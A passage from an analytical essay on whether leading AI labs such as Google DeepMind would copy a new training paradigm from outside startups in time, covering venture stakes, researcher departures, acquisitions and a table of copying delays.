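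In every other respect they are poor examples of the outsider in Byrnes's story, whose method nobody wants to fund. GV, Alphabet's venture arm, explains in *Better Wings* that it backed Flapping Airplanes because it doubts that the next leap will come from a bigger cluster. It adds that firms that funded the established labs are funding this one too. Investors seem to be hedging against the failure of the established approach, and Alphabet has done so at least three times if Google's own stake in Ineffable counts. A shareholding doesn't give Google DeepMind a right to see anyone's research, but it does make it more likely that someone at Alphabet would hear early about a method that worked.

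### Research inside the labs, and researchers who leave

The labs haven't abandoned other approaches. In October 2026 Google released Genie 4, a world model that creates scenes a user can explore and change in real time, to a small group of testers. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) describes its physics and sound, and Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* calls it the company's most realistic and interactive world model. Genie generates what the user sees, which LeCun considers wasteful, so the lab hasn't adopted his method of predicting embeddings. But if that method turned out to work much better, Google DeepMind would already have the chips to train large world models and people who know how to do it.

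Google DeepMind has been losing researchers to startups. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reports that former members of the Genie team founded Emulate. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that four of the six people who joined Ineffable as "cofounders" in September also came from Google DeepMind. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolab founders from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs it tracks combined.

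These departures make a breakthrough outside the labs more likely, because they put experienced researchers in companies devoted to a single idea. But they don't make a surprise much more likely, because former colleagues at the labs know roughly what the founders are working on and how seriously to take them. A lab would have far less warning of a breakthrough by a group it had never heard of.

Labs can also get people back. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, Amazon hired the founders of Adept, and Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, one of whom had co-written the transformer paper. Radical Ventures expects larger companies to take over the researchers and technology of most neolabs that don't reach the frontier. It warns, however, that there are few possible buyers and that regulators have begun to look more closely at such deals.

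None of those three companies had a new paradigm to sell, since all of them built on transformers. SAP's purchase of Prior Labs, which Leonis Capital cites as a case of successful research attracting a buyer, is a slightly closer precedent because Prior Labs developed models for tables of data rather than text. But SAP is a software company, not a frontier lab. Google's $44 million purchase of DNNresearch is the best example of a leading company buying a new paradigm. Flapping Airplanes would cost more than a hundred times as much at its October valuation. Google could afford that, but founders who believed they were months away from superintelligence might refuse to sell at any price.

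### Which methods the labs would adopt in time

The table shows how much of the remaining research, which Byrnes puts at 0–30 person-years, an outside team of fifteen could finish before a lab had its own version of the method. It uses the copying delays and assumes that the team announces its first clearly relevant result immediately.

| Lab's delay | Work done by the outsider | Share of 30 person-years |
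|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 3 person-years | 10% |
| 4 months | 5 person-years | 17% |
| 12 months | 15 person-years | 50% |

If the work took the full 30 person-years, a lab would catch up well before the end, even after a year's delay, and could then put more people and chips on the problem. If it took only two person-years, the outsider would finish before the fastest copier caught up. Most of Byrnes's range lies above 5 person-years, so an outsider that announced its first success would probably lose to a lab that copied as quickly as DeepSeek did. The outsider would have to keep its results secret from the start to stay ahead.

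The leading labs would most likely adopt a new method in time if it improved visibly and worked better with more hardware. JEPAs, with their published code and steady gains, fit this description. Several labs could be training their own versions before the method was good enough to matter. The labs would most likely also be in time to adopt a new network design that made language models cheaper to train, because a lab could test it within days on its existing software.

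Everyone would take longer to adopt a method that ran badly on existing chips. The leading labs would still have an advantage, because Google and some other large companies design their own chips, while a start-up would have to find a manufacturer.

The leading labs would probably be too late if a method developed as Byrnes expects and its inventors kept it secret. The method would have to look unpromising until nearly the end, train on hardware its inventors already owned, and need only a few more person-years of work after its first real success. The inventors would also have to tell nobody about that success. Flourish could hardly be that group, since it has already told investors what it is looking for, plans to buy electron microscopes and is negotiating with a chipmaker.
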